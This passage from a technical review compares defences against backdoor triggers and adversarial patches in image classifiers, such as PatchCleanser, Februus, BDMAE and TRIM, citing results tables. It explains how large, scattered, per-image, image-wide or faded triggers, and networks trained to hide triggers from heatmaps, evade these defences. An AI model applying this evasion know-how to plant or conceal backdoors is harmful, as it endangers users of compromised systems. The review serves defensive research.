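- A disagreer passes the second round. One of its second masks was C, which gave the true label. All its labels match, so the returned label is true.
- No disagreer passes, and the program returns the majority label. If that label were false, C would be a disagreer. All of C's second-round labels are true, so C would have passed and the program would never have reached this step.

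PatchCleanser's theorem is about adversarial patches, but its proof treats the network as an arbitrary rule that assigns labels to pictures, so the guarantee holds whatever the reason the network responds to the patch, including a backdoor. It holds even if the trigger works on only one class or one picture, because PatchCleanser, unlike SentiNet, uses only the picture it receives.

An attacker who controls training can still make the guarantee useless. For example, the network could learn to treat a blank rectangle as a trigger, so that hardly any picture would meet the two-mask condition. A defender could notice this before using the network by checking the condition on clean pictures with known labels, without needing any triggered ones. With 36 masks, the check covers 666 different pairs per picture. The share of pictures that pass, called certified accuracy, is a lower limit on restored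 accuracy across the tested pictures against any trigger that the masks can cover. The defender cannot run the same check on an incoming picture because its true label is unknown.

With a vision transformer on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, PatchCleanser had a clean accuracy of 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the network alone. Its certified accuracy was 62.1% against a square covering 2% of the picture, the size of the sticker in the example. On 1,000 of the ImageNet photographs, accuracy was 77.2% under one actual patch attack and 69.9% under a stronger one, both above the certified accuracy of 63.6% for that subset.

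The guarantee depends on the estimated size and shape of the trigger. If the trigger is larger than estimated, the covering condition may fail. Xiang and colleagues combined masks for six shapes to cover every possible rectangle with an area of up to 1% of the picture. Certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet photographs was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% when they assumed a square. Triggers in several pieces need combinations of masks, which require even more computation.

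### PatchCleanser on backdoored networks

Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser only on networks without a backdoor. Sun and colleagues later ran it on backdoored networks to compare it with BDMAE. They tested the standard version and their own variant, which takes a majority vote when the second-round labels disagree. The table shows averages over several small patch triggers.

| Pictures | Defence | Clean accuracy | Restored accuracy | Attack success rate |
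|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 93.3% | 0.9% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 89.9% | 43.9% | 55.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Variant | 57.6% | 86.1% | 1.9% |
| Faces, 170 people | None | 95.5% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Faces, 170 people | Standard | 93.0% | 43.0% | 56.9% |
| Faces, 170 people | Variant | 50.7% | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | None | 84.0% | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | Standard | 79.6% | 45.7% | 49.4% |
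| ImageNet, 50 classes | Variant | 54.1% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

The standard version kept most of the clean accuracy but let about half of the attacks through. The variant stopped nearly all attacks but mislabelled almost half of the clean images. These results are consistent with the theorem, which covers only images that meet the two-mask condition.

Sun and colleagues attribute the failures of the standard version to unstable labels in the second round. A single unstable label can let the attack succeed, for example when only one mask covers the whole sticker on the stop sign and any visible piece of the sticker still activates the backdoor.

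| Round | Masks in place | Label |
|---|---|---|
| First | Each of the 35 masks that leave some of the sticker visible | Speed limit |
| First | The mask over the sticker | Stop |
| Second | The mask over the sticker, with each of 35 second masks | Stop |
| Second | The mask over the sticker, with one that hides most of the lettering | Yield |

The majority label after the first round is "speed limit", and only the mask over the sticker gives a different label. In the second round, that mask gets 35 "stop" labels and one "yield", which is not the attacker's label. Because the labels do not all match, the program discards the mask, although it was the only one that removed the trigger. No disagreeing masks are left, so the program returns "speed limit".

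Even a good classifier can fail this way. If each of the 35 additional masks had an independent 98% chance of leaving the label correct, all 35 would do so only 49% of the time. The measured results fit this account. On CIFAR-10, restored accuracy and attack success rate add up to 98.9%, so nearly every triggered image that PatchCleanser failed to repair got the attacker's label.

The same default protects clean pictures. If the mask over the lettering changes a clean stop sign's label to "yield" in the first round, the other 35 labels are still "stop". The standard version accepts "yield" only if every second-round label is also "yield". The variant probably accepts it if most of them are, which would explain the large loss of clean accuracy.

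Training the network on partly covered pictures makes its labels more stable. Xiang and colleagues placed two blank 128 × 128 squares at random on 224 × 224 training pictures. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 39.4% to 78.8%. On photographs of house numbers, where a mask can hide part of the only digit that matters, it rose from 0.9% to 65.3%. Sun and colleagues describe no such training, which probably explains much of the poor result. German traffic signs also depend on small details, and the standard version restored only 10.0% of them.

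A customer who can only query a network cannot retrain it, and an attacker who supplies the network has no reason to help. A defender with the weights and enough labelled images could retrain it, but would then have to check whether the backdoor survived and how well the defence worked.

Xiang and colleagues also describe a faster second round, called challenger masking. It picks two masks whose labels differ, applies both, and discards the one whose label loses. It has the same guarantee and slightly lower clean accuracy. The mask over the sticker would only have to win the comparisons it enters, instead of needing 36 matching labels. This might stop more of the attacks that get past the standard version, but Sun and colleagues did not test it.

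### Looking for unusual texture

Many patch defences locate the patch by its appearance, then cover or repaint it. This takes fewer queries than masking each part of the picture in turn and can give a more precise outline, but it works only if the patch looks different from its surroundings in the expected way.

Tarchoun and colleagues' method, Jedi, slides a small window over the picture and computes the entropy at each position. It keeps positions above the threshold

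μ + (w₁ + w₂)σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in clean pictures. The defender sets w₁ according to the acceptable risk, and w₂ adjusts the threshold to the current picture. A busy street needs a higher threshold than a clear sky. Jedi then drops scattered spots, which usually come from ordinary edges, and a small autoencoder extends the remaining ones into the likely shape of a patch. Inpainting fills the resulting mask.

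Tarchoun and colleagues tested Jedi on four kinds of adversarial patch but no backdoor triggers. Jedi's localization score was between 87% and 93% for three kinds and 38.8% for the fourth, which was designed to look like a natural image. An older method that detects sharp changes in brightness scored 73.1% on the fourth kind. These results weaken the claim that high entropy reveals even a realistic patch.

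A plain yellow sticker would be even harder for Jedi to locate, because it has almost no entropy and would lower the entropy of any window it filled. This is a fairly safe inference from how the method works. A printed flower would have about as much entropy as any photograph, and only a trigger made of noise would have the high entropy that Jedi detects. Jedi would more likely repaint the detailed parts of a clean picture than the sticker.

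Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023) use a similar cue, a high density of edges. On images with adversarial patches, their method reached an intersection over union above 0.88. The cue may work less well for a plain sticker on a stop sign, because the sticker has edges only along its outline and the sign's lettering has far more.

*SpaNN* (2025) detects several adversarial patches at once from saliency at a range of thresholds. It looks for regions that strongly influence the network, so it could also detect an ordinary sticker if the sticker dominates the prediction. SentiNet and Februus also assume this dominance, but using many thresholds avoids depending on a single cut-off. *SpaNN* also describes a version of Jedi that flags a picture if repainting changes the label. This check would not flag a picture for a detailed background that has no effect on the label, but it could not find a plain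 sticker that the entropy map had missed.

### Training a network to recognize patches

Liu and colleagues trained a segmentation network to mark patch pixels, rather than choosing a cue themselves. They first trained it on 55,000 pictures with ready-made adversarial patches, then optimized new patches against the network itself and trained it to find those too.

A further step corrects incomplete outlines. If the patch is a square with sides of s pixels, the program considers every square of that size and keeps those for which

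(pixels where the square and the marked region differ) / s² ≤ γ

The final mask is the union of these squares. Suppose the segmentation network marks 900 of the sticker's 1,024 pixels and 60 pixels outside it. It has missed 124 pixels and wrongly marked 60, for a total of 184 errors, or about 0.18 of the sticker's area. This is below γ = 0.2, so the sticker's own square is included and the final mask covers the whole sticker. Completing the mask can therefore prevent leftover pieces of a trigger from activating a backdoor, provided the network has found most of the trigger.

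On COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, the object detector's average precision on clean images was 49.0% with or without the defence. A 100 × 100 pixel patch reduced it to 14.4%. The defence raised average precision under attack to 45.0%, or 44.0% when the attacker also optimized the patch against the defence. Training on ready-made patches alone gave only 18.7% against such an attacker, so most of the protection came from the second stage. On photographs of printed patches, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 7.97% to 2.17%.

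Liu and colleagues did not test backdoor triggers. They trained their segmentation network on optimized patterns, which rarely occur in ordinary photographs. This probably explains why the defence did so little harm to clean pictures, and it also suggests that the network would often miss a Post-it note used as a trigger. A defender could add stickers to the training pictures, but the network would then remove harmless stickers and perhaps parts of signs, which have similar plain colours and sharp edges.

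### Looking for what diffusion models cannot restore

*Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2024) presents DIFFender, which was developed after DiffPure failed against adversarial patches. DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes it. A little noise left the patch in place, and a lot destroyed the rest of the picture. But at an intermediate level, the patch varied between denoised copies while the rest hardly changed.

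DIFFender finds an adversarial patch by comparing two denoised versions of the same picture. It adds noise to the picture, then uses a diffusion model to denoise it once with a text prompt such as "adversarial" and once with an empty prompt. It repeats this three times, averages the differences between the two versions and applies a threshold to get a mask. After smoothing and enlarging the mask, it repaints the masked region with the same diffusion model. A few example pictures are enough to tune the prompt.

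Wei and colleagues evaluate their defence on adversarial patches in image classification, face recognition and real scenes. They suggest that patches stand out because they are more complex than natural images, or because they are meaningful stickers in unsuitable places. If the second explanation is right, an ordinary sticker could also stand out. But notes stuck on signs are common enough that a diffusion model might restore one consistently, and a prompt tuned on adversarial patches might not help detect it.

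Later methods vary this idea. *DiffPAD* (2025) shrinks the image, restores its resolution with a diffusion model, locates the patch with an adjustable threshold, and repaints that area. Shrinking destroys fine noise but hardly changes a plain yellow square, so a sticker would probably look almost the same after restoration, except at its edges. *Diffbias* detects errors that unnatural patterns cause at selected denoising steps, but a sticker with natural colours and textures might not cause them. *DISPATCH*, by Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, uses diffusion models to defend object detectors, without the usual steps of detecting a patch and removing it.

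*PatchBlock* (2026) is a lightweight patch defence for small embedded devices. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) is for vision transformers, which divide a picture into pieces called tokens. It separates out some of the tokens and applies random transformations to them. Both papers cite ODDR, a 2025 defence that looks for patches as statistical outliers. A yellow sticker on a red sign might be an outlier in colour, but a harmless reflection might be one too.

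The last column of the table is inferred from how each method works, not from tests.

| Method | Cue | Tested or intended for | Would a plain sticker show the cue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi | High entropy | Adversarial patches | No |
| Bunzel and colleagues | Many edges | Adversarial patches | Only at its outline |
| *SpaNN* | Saliency at many thresholds | Adversarial patches | Yes, if it dominates the prediction |
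| Segment and Complete | Learned patch patterns | Adversarial patches | Probably not |
| DIFFender | Differences between denoised copies | Adversarial patches | Perhaps, if it looks out of place |
| *DiffPAD* | Detail lost in restoration | Adversarial patches | Mostly at its edges |
| *Diffbias* | Denoising errors | Adversarial patches | Probably not |

Sun and colleagues provide some direct evidence on real triggers by testing BDMAE's appearance score and label score separately. On faces with small icons as triggers, the average attack success rate was about 23% after defence with the appearance score alone, and 44% for the worst icon. With the label score alone, it was about 2%. An appearance-based method can therefore detect an ordinary-looking trigger, but the trigger can be much easier to find by its effect on the label.

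## Triggers that are large, scattered, faint or spread over the whole image

A small sticker is the easiest trigger to remove, because cutting out 2% of the image can eliminate all of it. Attackers can also use triggers that cover a third of the image, lie in several pieces, change from one image to the next, or alter every pixel slightly. These triggers disrupt different steps of locating and removing them, so a defence that works against one may fail against another.

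### Large triggers

SentiNet tests a suspect region by pasting it onto clean pictures, and this test fails when the trigger is large. If the region covers 80% of the picture, it hides so much of each clean picture that the network no longer predicts the original class, whether SentiNet pastes the suspect content or fills the region with noise. Comparing the two results therefore does not show whether the content mattered.

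Chou and colleagues measured this effect by varying the size and transparency of an adversarial patch. The larger the patch, the less confident the network was when noise replaced it. Partly transparent patches that covered more than about 35% of the image could fall below SentiNet's boundary and still fool the network 90% of the time. In the main test, SentiNet detected 98.5% of attacks with a patch that covered about 25% of the image. Size alone may not explain the difference, because the patches also differed in transparency.

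An effective attack can escape detection under the boundary from the earlier invented example, 1.2 minus the confidence. If a trigger takes over 90 of 100 pictures, SentiNet flags it only when the average confidence with noise is above about 0.37. Even if it takes over all 100, the confidence still has to be above 0.27.

Chou and colleagues point out that a large enough photograph of a real toaster has the same effect as the toaster patch, and ask what should then count as an attack. The question matters in practice for backdoors because a trigger can be a normal object. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a composite attack that combines two ordinary pictures. For example, the network predicts "cat" when a car picture also contains an airplane, and only the wrong label reveals that the airplane is a trigger.

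Februus has trouble at a later step, when it repaints the region it has removed. Doan and colleagues enlarged the Post-it trigger on German traffic signs until it covered a quarter of the picture. Februus still removed the trigger, and the attack success rate after the defence was 1.93% at that size and 0% for smaller triggers. But accuracy on the repainted signs began to fall once the trigger covered more than 14% of the picture, because the repainting network could not reconstruct so much of the sign. At 25%, accuracy was 80.61%, compared with 96.64% in the main test, and about 17% of the signs got a wrong label that was not the attacker's.

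This result depends on a heatmap that covers the whole trigger, but Grad-CAM did not always produce one in the tests by Lin and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues. A large trigger can therefore defeat Februus if it is not fully removed or if removing it also removes too much of the image.

Doan and colleagues suggest training the repainting network on more unlabelled pictures, or using labelled ones to reward repairs that the classifier labels correctly. Either change might help with textures and shapes, but the network still couldn't recover a digit that the trigger hides completely.

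Other defences have settings that limit the size of the trigger they can handle. BDMAE repaints at most 25% of the picture, so at least a sixth of a sticker that covers 30% would remain. TRIM does not test any region larger than 25% of the picture, so it would skip the same sticker if its segmentation program outlined the sticker as one region. The "larger" triggers in TRIM's size test were 7 × 7 pixels on a 32 × 32 picture, which is less than 5% of the area.

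PatchCleanser has no such limit, but its masks must grow with the trigger. For a square trigger that covers a quarter of a 224 × 224 pixel picture, its formula gives masks 130 pixels wide, each hiding about 34% of the picture. Two masks can hide up to two thirds of it, and the guarantee holds only if the network can still classify the picture correctly from what is left.

Doan and colleagues reply that people would notice a large trigger in a physical scene. A note that covers a quarter of a stop sign is hard to miss, but the argument is weaker if nobody looks at the sign before the car reaches it, or if the large object seems to belong there, such as a printed shirt in a face photograph. The argument does not apply when the attacker uploads a digital picture that only a program will process.

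### Triggers in several pieces

Whether scattering a trigger helps the attacker depends on whether the network has learned to respond to each piece or only to all of them together. Suppose the trigger consists of four small squares, one in each corner. If the backdoor activates only when all four are present, removing any one disables it, but if a single square is enough, the defence has to remove all four.

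TRIM repaints one region at a time and checks whether the label changes. It does well when the backdoor needs several pieces of the trigger to work. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy argue that removing some parts of a distributed trigger can weaken it enough to change the prediction. They tested a distributed attack on CIFAR-10. In the original form of this attack, several participants in joint training each plant part of the pattern. TRIM reduced the attack success rate from 88.21% to 2.03%, while FLARE, the next best defence, reduced it to 7.20%. Clean accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points with TRIM. These results suggest that the network needed more than one piece, but the paper does not report how well each piece worked alone.

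Sun and colleagues tested an attack that puts a 3 × 3 pixel checkerboard in each corner of the image and leaves the labels of the poisoned training images correct. On German traffic signs, the attack succeeded 94.7% of the time without a defence, 99.9% with the standard version of PatchCleanser, and 94.0% with their variant of it.

PatchCleanser fails when the trigger has a part in each corner, because no rectangle can cover all four corners without covering the whole image. If any visible corner is enough to activate the backdoor, the network gives the target label under every mask in the first round, so PatchCleanser returns that label immediately.

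BDMAE restored at least 93% of the same signs, probably because of its image score rather than its label score. On an enlarged 32 × 32 picture, each corner square touches four cells of the autoencoder's grid, or 16 of 196 for the whole trigger. A random mask that hides three quarters of the cells hides all 16 less than 1% of the time. If one corner is enough to activate the backdoor, almost none of the 25 masks would change the label. The image score does not depend on the label and can mark each corner separately. In Sun and colleagues' published example of this attack, it finds the corners after ten rounds of refinement.

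Februus's results on CIFAR-10 images with the four-corner trigger varied with the heatmap used. With XGradCAM, 33.9% of attacks still succeeded and restored accuracy was 63.7%. With Grad-CAM++, the figures were 10.4% and 85.7%. A heatmap can have several hot spots, but each one has to pass the same threshold.

A very light blur over the whole picture did better than either, leaving an attack success rate of 0.7% and restoring 92.3% of the pictures. Blurring easily disrupts a checkerboard of single pixels because averaging neighbouring black and white squares turns them grey. The same blur hardly affected a trigger made of one coloured pixel, which still succeeded 99.4% of the time on CIFAR-10. The checkerboard result is therefore weak evidence that blurring works on scattered triggers in general.

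An attacker can also scatter the pieces over the object instead of the corners. *BadPatches* (2025), which attacks vision networks that send different parts of a picture to different subnetworks, compares a 12 × 12 pixel black square with a version split into 3 × 3 squares, placed on the 16 most salient parts of the picture. Both versions change 144 pixels. A defence could remove the single square with one cut, but the scattered version would need 16 cuts in the places that matter most for recognizing the object, leaving the repainting network little of the object to work from.

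### Triggers made for each picture

In an input-aware attack, a generator network takes each image as input and makes a trigger for it. According to *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, one network produces the pattern and another sets its shape and position, while the number of changed pixels stays fixed. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the triggers were irregular coloured curves or shapes, often fragmented, on CIFAR-10 images and patches of colour on traffic signs.

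Februus, BDMAE and TRIM should have an advantage over SentiNet here, because they repair the original picture without pasting anything onto other images. But they still have to find the trigger, and a thin curve fits poorly into a coarse heatmap or a grid of square cells.

The next table shows some of Sun and colleagues' results. ShrinkPad is at its stronger setting.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: attack success rate | CIFAR-10: restored accuracy | Traffic signs: attack success rate |
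|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 1.6% | 98.7% |
| Februus, XGradCAM | 68.1% | 29.9% | 24.8% |
| Februus, Grad-CAM++ | 35.9% | 55.8% | 12.2% |
| ShrinkPad | 7.1% | 80.6% | 32.5% |
| BDMAE, Base | 10.5% | 81.8% | 21.4% |
| BDMAE, Large | 13.0% | 80.0% | 27.4% |

On CIFAR-10, BDMAE restored far more pictures than Februus, but hardly more than ShrinkPad, which simply shrinks them. On traffic signs, BDMAE let through more attacks than Februus did with Grad-CAM++, although Sun and colleagues describe BDMAE's accuracy as consistently high. ShrinkPad is not a general solution either, since the same setting let through 57.9% of attacks that used ordinary small patches on CIFAR-10.

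The standard version of PatchCleanser let through 73.8% of input-aware attacks on CIFAR-10, and the variant let through 26.3%. Both assume that one small rectangle can cover the trigger, which is often false when the trigger is a long or broken curve.

A repair can work without removing the whole curve. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a picture of a dog has a red line and a blue line across it. BDMAE repainted only the red line, and the network then labelled the picture correctly, so the blue line alone was evidently not enough to activate the backdoor in that picture.

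Input-aware triggers were also the hardest for TRIM. On CIFAR-10, it reduced their success rate from 98.12% to 16.34%, while the distributed trigger's rate fell to 2.03%. The other defences left input-aware triggers with higher success rates, at 21.60% for FLARE, 31.40% for ZIP and 47.30% for ShrinkPad.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy give two reasons. Triggers that differ from picture to picture rarely match an entry in TRIM's cache, and they are harder to isolate as regions. The cache is unlikely to explain much, because TRIM tests any unmatched region from scratch. Isolation is the more plausible reason, since a segmentation program may split a thin curve or merge it with the object behind it.

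Another test of TRIM supports this. It used the attack from *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023), whose trigger is a visible object that suits the scene and looks different in each image. TRIM reduced the attack's success rate from 91.61% to 5.13% on ImageNet-10, so a trigger that varies is not necessarily hard to remove if it has a clear outline. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests used different datasets, and the ImageNet-10 images are much larger.

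### What image-wide triggers change

Four common image-wide triggers alter the picture in different ways:

- Blending mixes another picture into the whole image at low strength. Researchers often use a drawing of Hello Kitty, which shows up as a pale ghost over the original.
- A sinusoidal signal makes the brightness rise and fall in regular waves, which look like faint stripes. If the wave has a height of 20, pixels that all had a brightness of 180 now vary between 160 and 200.
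- A reflection adds a faint second scene, as when someone takes a photograph through a window. Abbasi and colleagues call this a natural trigger because real photographs contain reflections too.
- Warping shifts pixels slightly along a smooth, elastic pattern, without adding any new content.

*WaNet* (2021) introduced the warping attack. Suppose the warp moves the border between a bright area (pixel value 180) and a dark one (pixel value 100) by half a pixel. The pixel at the border becomes (180 + 100) / 2 = 140. In the middle of a plain red area, the same shift changes nothing, because every pixel moves onto another of the same colour. The warp is therefore most visible along edges and lettering, which the network also needs to recognize the object.

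The stamping formula does not describe a warp, because the attacker has not pasted on a separate picture t. A defence cannot separate the warp from the lettering, so it can only repaint the lettering and would have to guess how it originally looked.

### Why cutting cannot separate the trigger from the picture

For a blended trigger, the mask in the stamping formula has the same small value α at every pixel:

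x' = (1 − α) * x + α * t

Suppose a defence marks a region r, cuts it out and fills it with new content g:

x'' = (1 − r) * x' + r * g

If the trigger is spread evenly over the image, removing a region that covers a fraction q of the image leaves a fraction 1 − q of both the trigger and the original picture. Enlarging the region therefore removes both at the same rate.

| Trigger | Share repainted | Share of the trigger left | Share of the picture left |
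|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker covering 2%, cut exactly | 2% | 0% | 98% |
| Blended picture | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Blended picture | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Blended picture | 90% | 10% | 10% |

If a trigger covers the whole image, BDMAE leaves at least three quarters of it at full strength, because it removes at most a quarter of the image. Removing 90% would probably disable the backdoor, but the network would have to recognize the object mostly from generated content.

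The network may not use every part of the trigger equally, so removing well-chosen parts could weaken the trigger more than removing random ones. But when Huang and colleagues reduced image-wide triggers to the parts that seemed to matter, those parts still covered about 40% of the picture. A defence can use such a pattern to flag the image, as theirs does, and still be unable to repair the image by removing those parts.

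Repainting can also restore the trigger. An inpainting program fills a hole to match its surroundings, which all contain the trigger if it covers the whole image. If faint stripes run up to the edge of the hole, for example, the program may continue them across it. How often this happens would depend on the program and on how visible the stripes are.

The formula suggests another kind of repair. A sticker destroys the pixels beneath it, but blending only fades them. A defender who knew t and α could recover the original exactly:

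x = (x' − α * t) / (1 − α)

In the earlier example, blending changed a pixel from 180 to 195. Reversing the blend gives (195 − 0.2 × 255) / 0.8 = 180. A real defender knows neither t nor α, but the example shows that the repair must correct every pixel slightly instead of replacing a few completely.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that BDMAE is for local triggers. If the trigger might cover the whole image, they suggest transforming the whole image before running BDMAE, but they leave this for future work. *SemPurify* (2026) notes that some earlier purification methods also struggle with triggers spread throughout the image.

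### Heatmaps of image-wide triggers

*WaNet* compares Grad-CAM heatmaps of warped images from a backdoored network with heatmaps from clean networks. The heatmaps look alike, and the paper concludes that Grad-CAM cannot detect the attack. If the heatmap still highlights the object, Februus would remove part of the object and leave most of the warp. Subramanya and colleagues' results on a vision transformer are consistent with this: covering the hottest area stopped few of the warping attacks.

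*Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports a similar result for very faint triggers. The heatmaps from four layers of a ResNet-18 looked much the same with and without the trigger, on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. Like *WaNet*, the paper gives only example heatmaps and doesn't measure how often a defence would fail.

Some image-wide triggers do change the heatmap. *Mask-based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) found that when a trigger across the whole image made an object detector mislabel the objects in it, the heatmap for the wrong class became stronger on all the objects and differed clearly from the heatmaps of clean images. The paper concludes that Grad-CAM could detect the attack.

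This would help a defence that rejects suspicious pictures more than one that repairs them. An unusual heatmap may reveal that something is wrong, but if all the objects are hot, it does not show what to cut out. The comparison may also exaggerate the difference. The researchers knew the attack, so they could compute the heatmap for the wrong class it produces. A clean picture doesn't contain that class, so its heatmap would normally show little heat anyway. A defender has no clean copy of the incoming picture to compare it with.

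### Different attacks with the name "Blended"

A defence can appear to stop image-wide triggers because researchers use the name "Blended" for different attacks. In *BadPatches* and *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers*, it means mixing a Hello Kitty image into the picture. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also uses it for a trigger mixed into the entire image.

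In *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), however, the Blended trigger on CIFAR-10 is a 3 × 3 pixel patch with a weight of 0.2, which is faint but covers less than 1% of the image. Readers therefore cannot tell from the weight alone whether a trigger is local or covers the whole image.

Sun and colleagues' Blended trigger is a faint 15 × 15 pixel patch of random noise in the lower right corner, covering about 0.4% of a 224 × 224 image. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* tests a similar trigger under the name "noise patch" and lists it separately from Blended. BDMAE's results on Blended are therefore evidence about faint local triggers, not image-wide ones.

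Faintness alone can make a trigger harder to remove. On ImageNet-10, BDMAE reduced the attack success rate for faint triggers from 68.4% to between 14.3% and 17.3%, compared with 3.9% to 4.8% for visible patches. Restored accuracy was also lower for faint triggers, at 68.0% to 73.1%, compared with 81.1% to 83.7% for visible patches. The image score depends on a visible difference between the trigger and the repainted content, which is small for a faint patch.

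ShrinkPad at its weaker setting did better here, with an attack success rate of 4.8% and a restored accuracy of 83.3%. Shrinking a picture averages neighbouring pixels, which weakens fine noise. On faces with the same kind of trigger, 21.4% of attacks still succeeded against Februus with XGradCAM and 23.6% with Grad-CAM++.

TRIM's results are harder to interpret. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report that TRIM reduced the success rate of the Blended attack from 100% to 6.13% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.97% to 6.12% on ImageNet-10, but the caption of their main table describes all the triggers in it as 3 × 3 pixels. If the caption is correct, Blended here means a small faint patch, as it does in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, and the table contains no test of a picture blended over the whole image.

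The results also suggest that the trigger was small. Because TRIM tests regions one at a time and skips the largest, at least three quarters of an evenly blended trigger would remain during each test, so the label would often stay the same. TRIM could still flag several regions and repaint much of the picture, but this seems unlikely because clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.87%, only about 3 points lower than without a defence. Anyone testing this directly would need to report the blending strength and the share of the picture the trigger covers.

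TRIM's tests on other datasets leave the same uncertainty. Blended had the highest remaining success rate of the three attacks on each dataset, including 10.08% on CIFAR-100 and 9.94% on Caltech-101. Either an image-wide trigger or a faint patch that the segmentation program sometimes misses could explain this equally well.

### Changing the trigger's strength after training

An attacker can use a different trigger strength in the attack than in training. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) showed that backdoors with a fixed trigger become less reliable if the trigger's appearance or location changes at test time. They also explored how a defender could exploit this. Their finding helps explain why shrinking or blurring an image sometimes stops the attack.

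*Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (USENIX Security, 2025) shows how an attacker can keep a backdoor working when the trigger's opacity changes at test time. The study varied the size and opacity of triggers separately in training and at test time. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, even the best attack trained at a single opacity succeeded only 10.61% of the time at its worst test opacity. Mixing triggers at 100% and 10% opacity in the training data raised this worst case to 92.77%. A defence that only fades the trigger would have little effect on such a network.

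An attacker can also hide the attack by making the trigger fainter at test time than it was in training. Scale-Up, a black-box detector, multiplies the image's pixel values and checks whether the prediction stays the same. When the trigger had full opacity in training and at test time, Scale-Up's AUROC was 0.96 (0.5 is chance). When the attacker reduced the opacity to 70% at test time only, its AUROC fell to 0.62, while the attack success rate fell only from 99.65% to 91.62%.

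Scale-Up does not look for a region, so these figures do not apply to defences that do. SentiNet may be less vulnerable to fading if the trigger is small, because it copies the faded sticker onto clean pictures together with the background showing through it. The sticker therefore keeps the strength that worked on the original picture. This depends on the heatmap finding the faded sticker, and heatmaps may become less precise as the trigger fades.

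## Triggers and models built to mislead the saliency map

An attacker who knows that a defence relies on a heatmap can try to keep the trigger out of it. If the trigger controls the prediction without appearing in the heatmap, SentiNet tests the wrong part of the image and Februus repaints the wrong part, so the trigger reaches the network intact.

### Patches made to stay out of the heatmap

Chou and colleagues tested parts of SentiNet against attackers who knew how it worked. The network in these tests had not been tampered with, and the attacker could change only the image.

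The SentiNet paper first shows that faint noise over a whole picture can imitate the heatmap of a toaster patch. It sets this result aside because SentiNet is meant for attackers who control only a small region. It then tests noise confined to one corner and meant to move the heat to the opposite corner, but the hot spot stays near the noise. The paper concludes that local noise affects only the heat around it, but gives only one example.

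Chou and colleagues ran a larger test of patches meant both to fool the network and to stay out of the heatmap. They varied the balance between the two aims and tried 40 patches for each balance, each on 100 photographs. They counted a patch as hidden if its overlap with the highlighted region was below 0.5. Patches that fooled the network more often were hidden less often, and at the best balance about 10% of attempts both fooled the network and stayed hidden.

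Chou and colleagues argue the remaining cases without testing them. A patch might contain a second pattern that makes SentiNet subtract part of its own mask, or it might confuse the algorithm that divides the picture into regions. They judge both to be very difficult or impossible. An attacker might also train the network to respond to the inert pattern that SentiNet uses for comparison. They reply that the defender can choose the pattern after training and check the network's response to it before using it. This is the only one of their cases in which the attacker changes the network, and they did not build such a network.

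Other evidence from December 2018 was less reassuring. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, also made patches designed to fool a network with no backdoor and avoid being highlighted by Grad-CAM. Each patch covered 8.2% of an ImageNet photograph, so a perfectly even heatmap would place 8.2% of its heat on the patch.

| Network | Patch | Pictures given the target class | Share of heat on the patch |
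|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | Ordinary | 99.98% | 76.3% |
| VGG-19 | Hidden | 77.9% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 100.0% | 61.9% |
| ResNet-34 | Hidden | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | Ordinary | 99.9% | 71.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | Hidden | 93.6% | 5.3% |

These figures are not directly comparable with the 10% in the SentiNet tests. They are separate averages for fooling the network and for hiding, so they do not show how often one patch did both. The researchers also made each patch for a single picture, while SentiNet looks for patches that work on many.

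However, Subramanya and colleagues also made reusable patches, one for each of 20 classes, and tested them on new pictures, using a network that other researchers had trained specifically to give accurate heatmaps. Seventeen of the 20 patches worked on more than 90% of the pictures, and none received more than 3.7% of the heatmap's total heat. This weakens the argument that a patch hidden from the heatmap stops working on other pictures.

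A patch could also change the heatmap far from itself. In one test, a patch in the top left corner raised the share of heat in the top right corner from 1.7% to 7.6%, and the attack succeeded on 83.5% of images.

### Networks trained to hide the trigger

Grad-CAM computes its heatmap only from the network's feature maps and gradients. An attacker who plants a backdoor, unlike one who makes an adversarial patch, may control the training that produces them. So if a patch is hard to hide from Grad-CAM on a clean network, that is weak evidence that a backdoor trigger would also be hard to hide.

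Doan and colleagues tested this stronger attacker by training networks to recognize Belgian traffic signs while keeping the trigger out of the heatmap. When training put little weight on hiding the trigger, it made little difference, and Februus still removed the trigger. With more weight on hiding it, accuracy and attack success both fell, and the network's average confidence dropped below 20%. They saw similar trends when they tried to shift the heatmap's focus elsewhere or make the heatmap random.

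"Februus" concludes that hiding the trigger from the saliency map conflicts with using it, and that a defender could recognize a disguised network by its low confidence. Its discussion of limitations is more cautious and says that an attacker who accepts this low confidence might evade the defense. A failed attempt to train such a network also shows only that one training method did not work.

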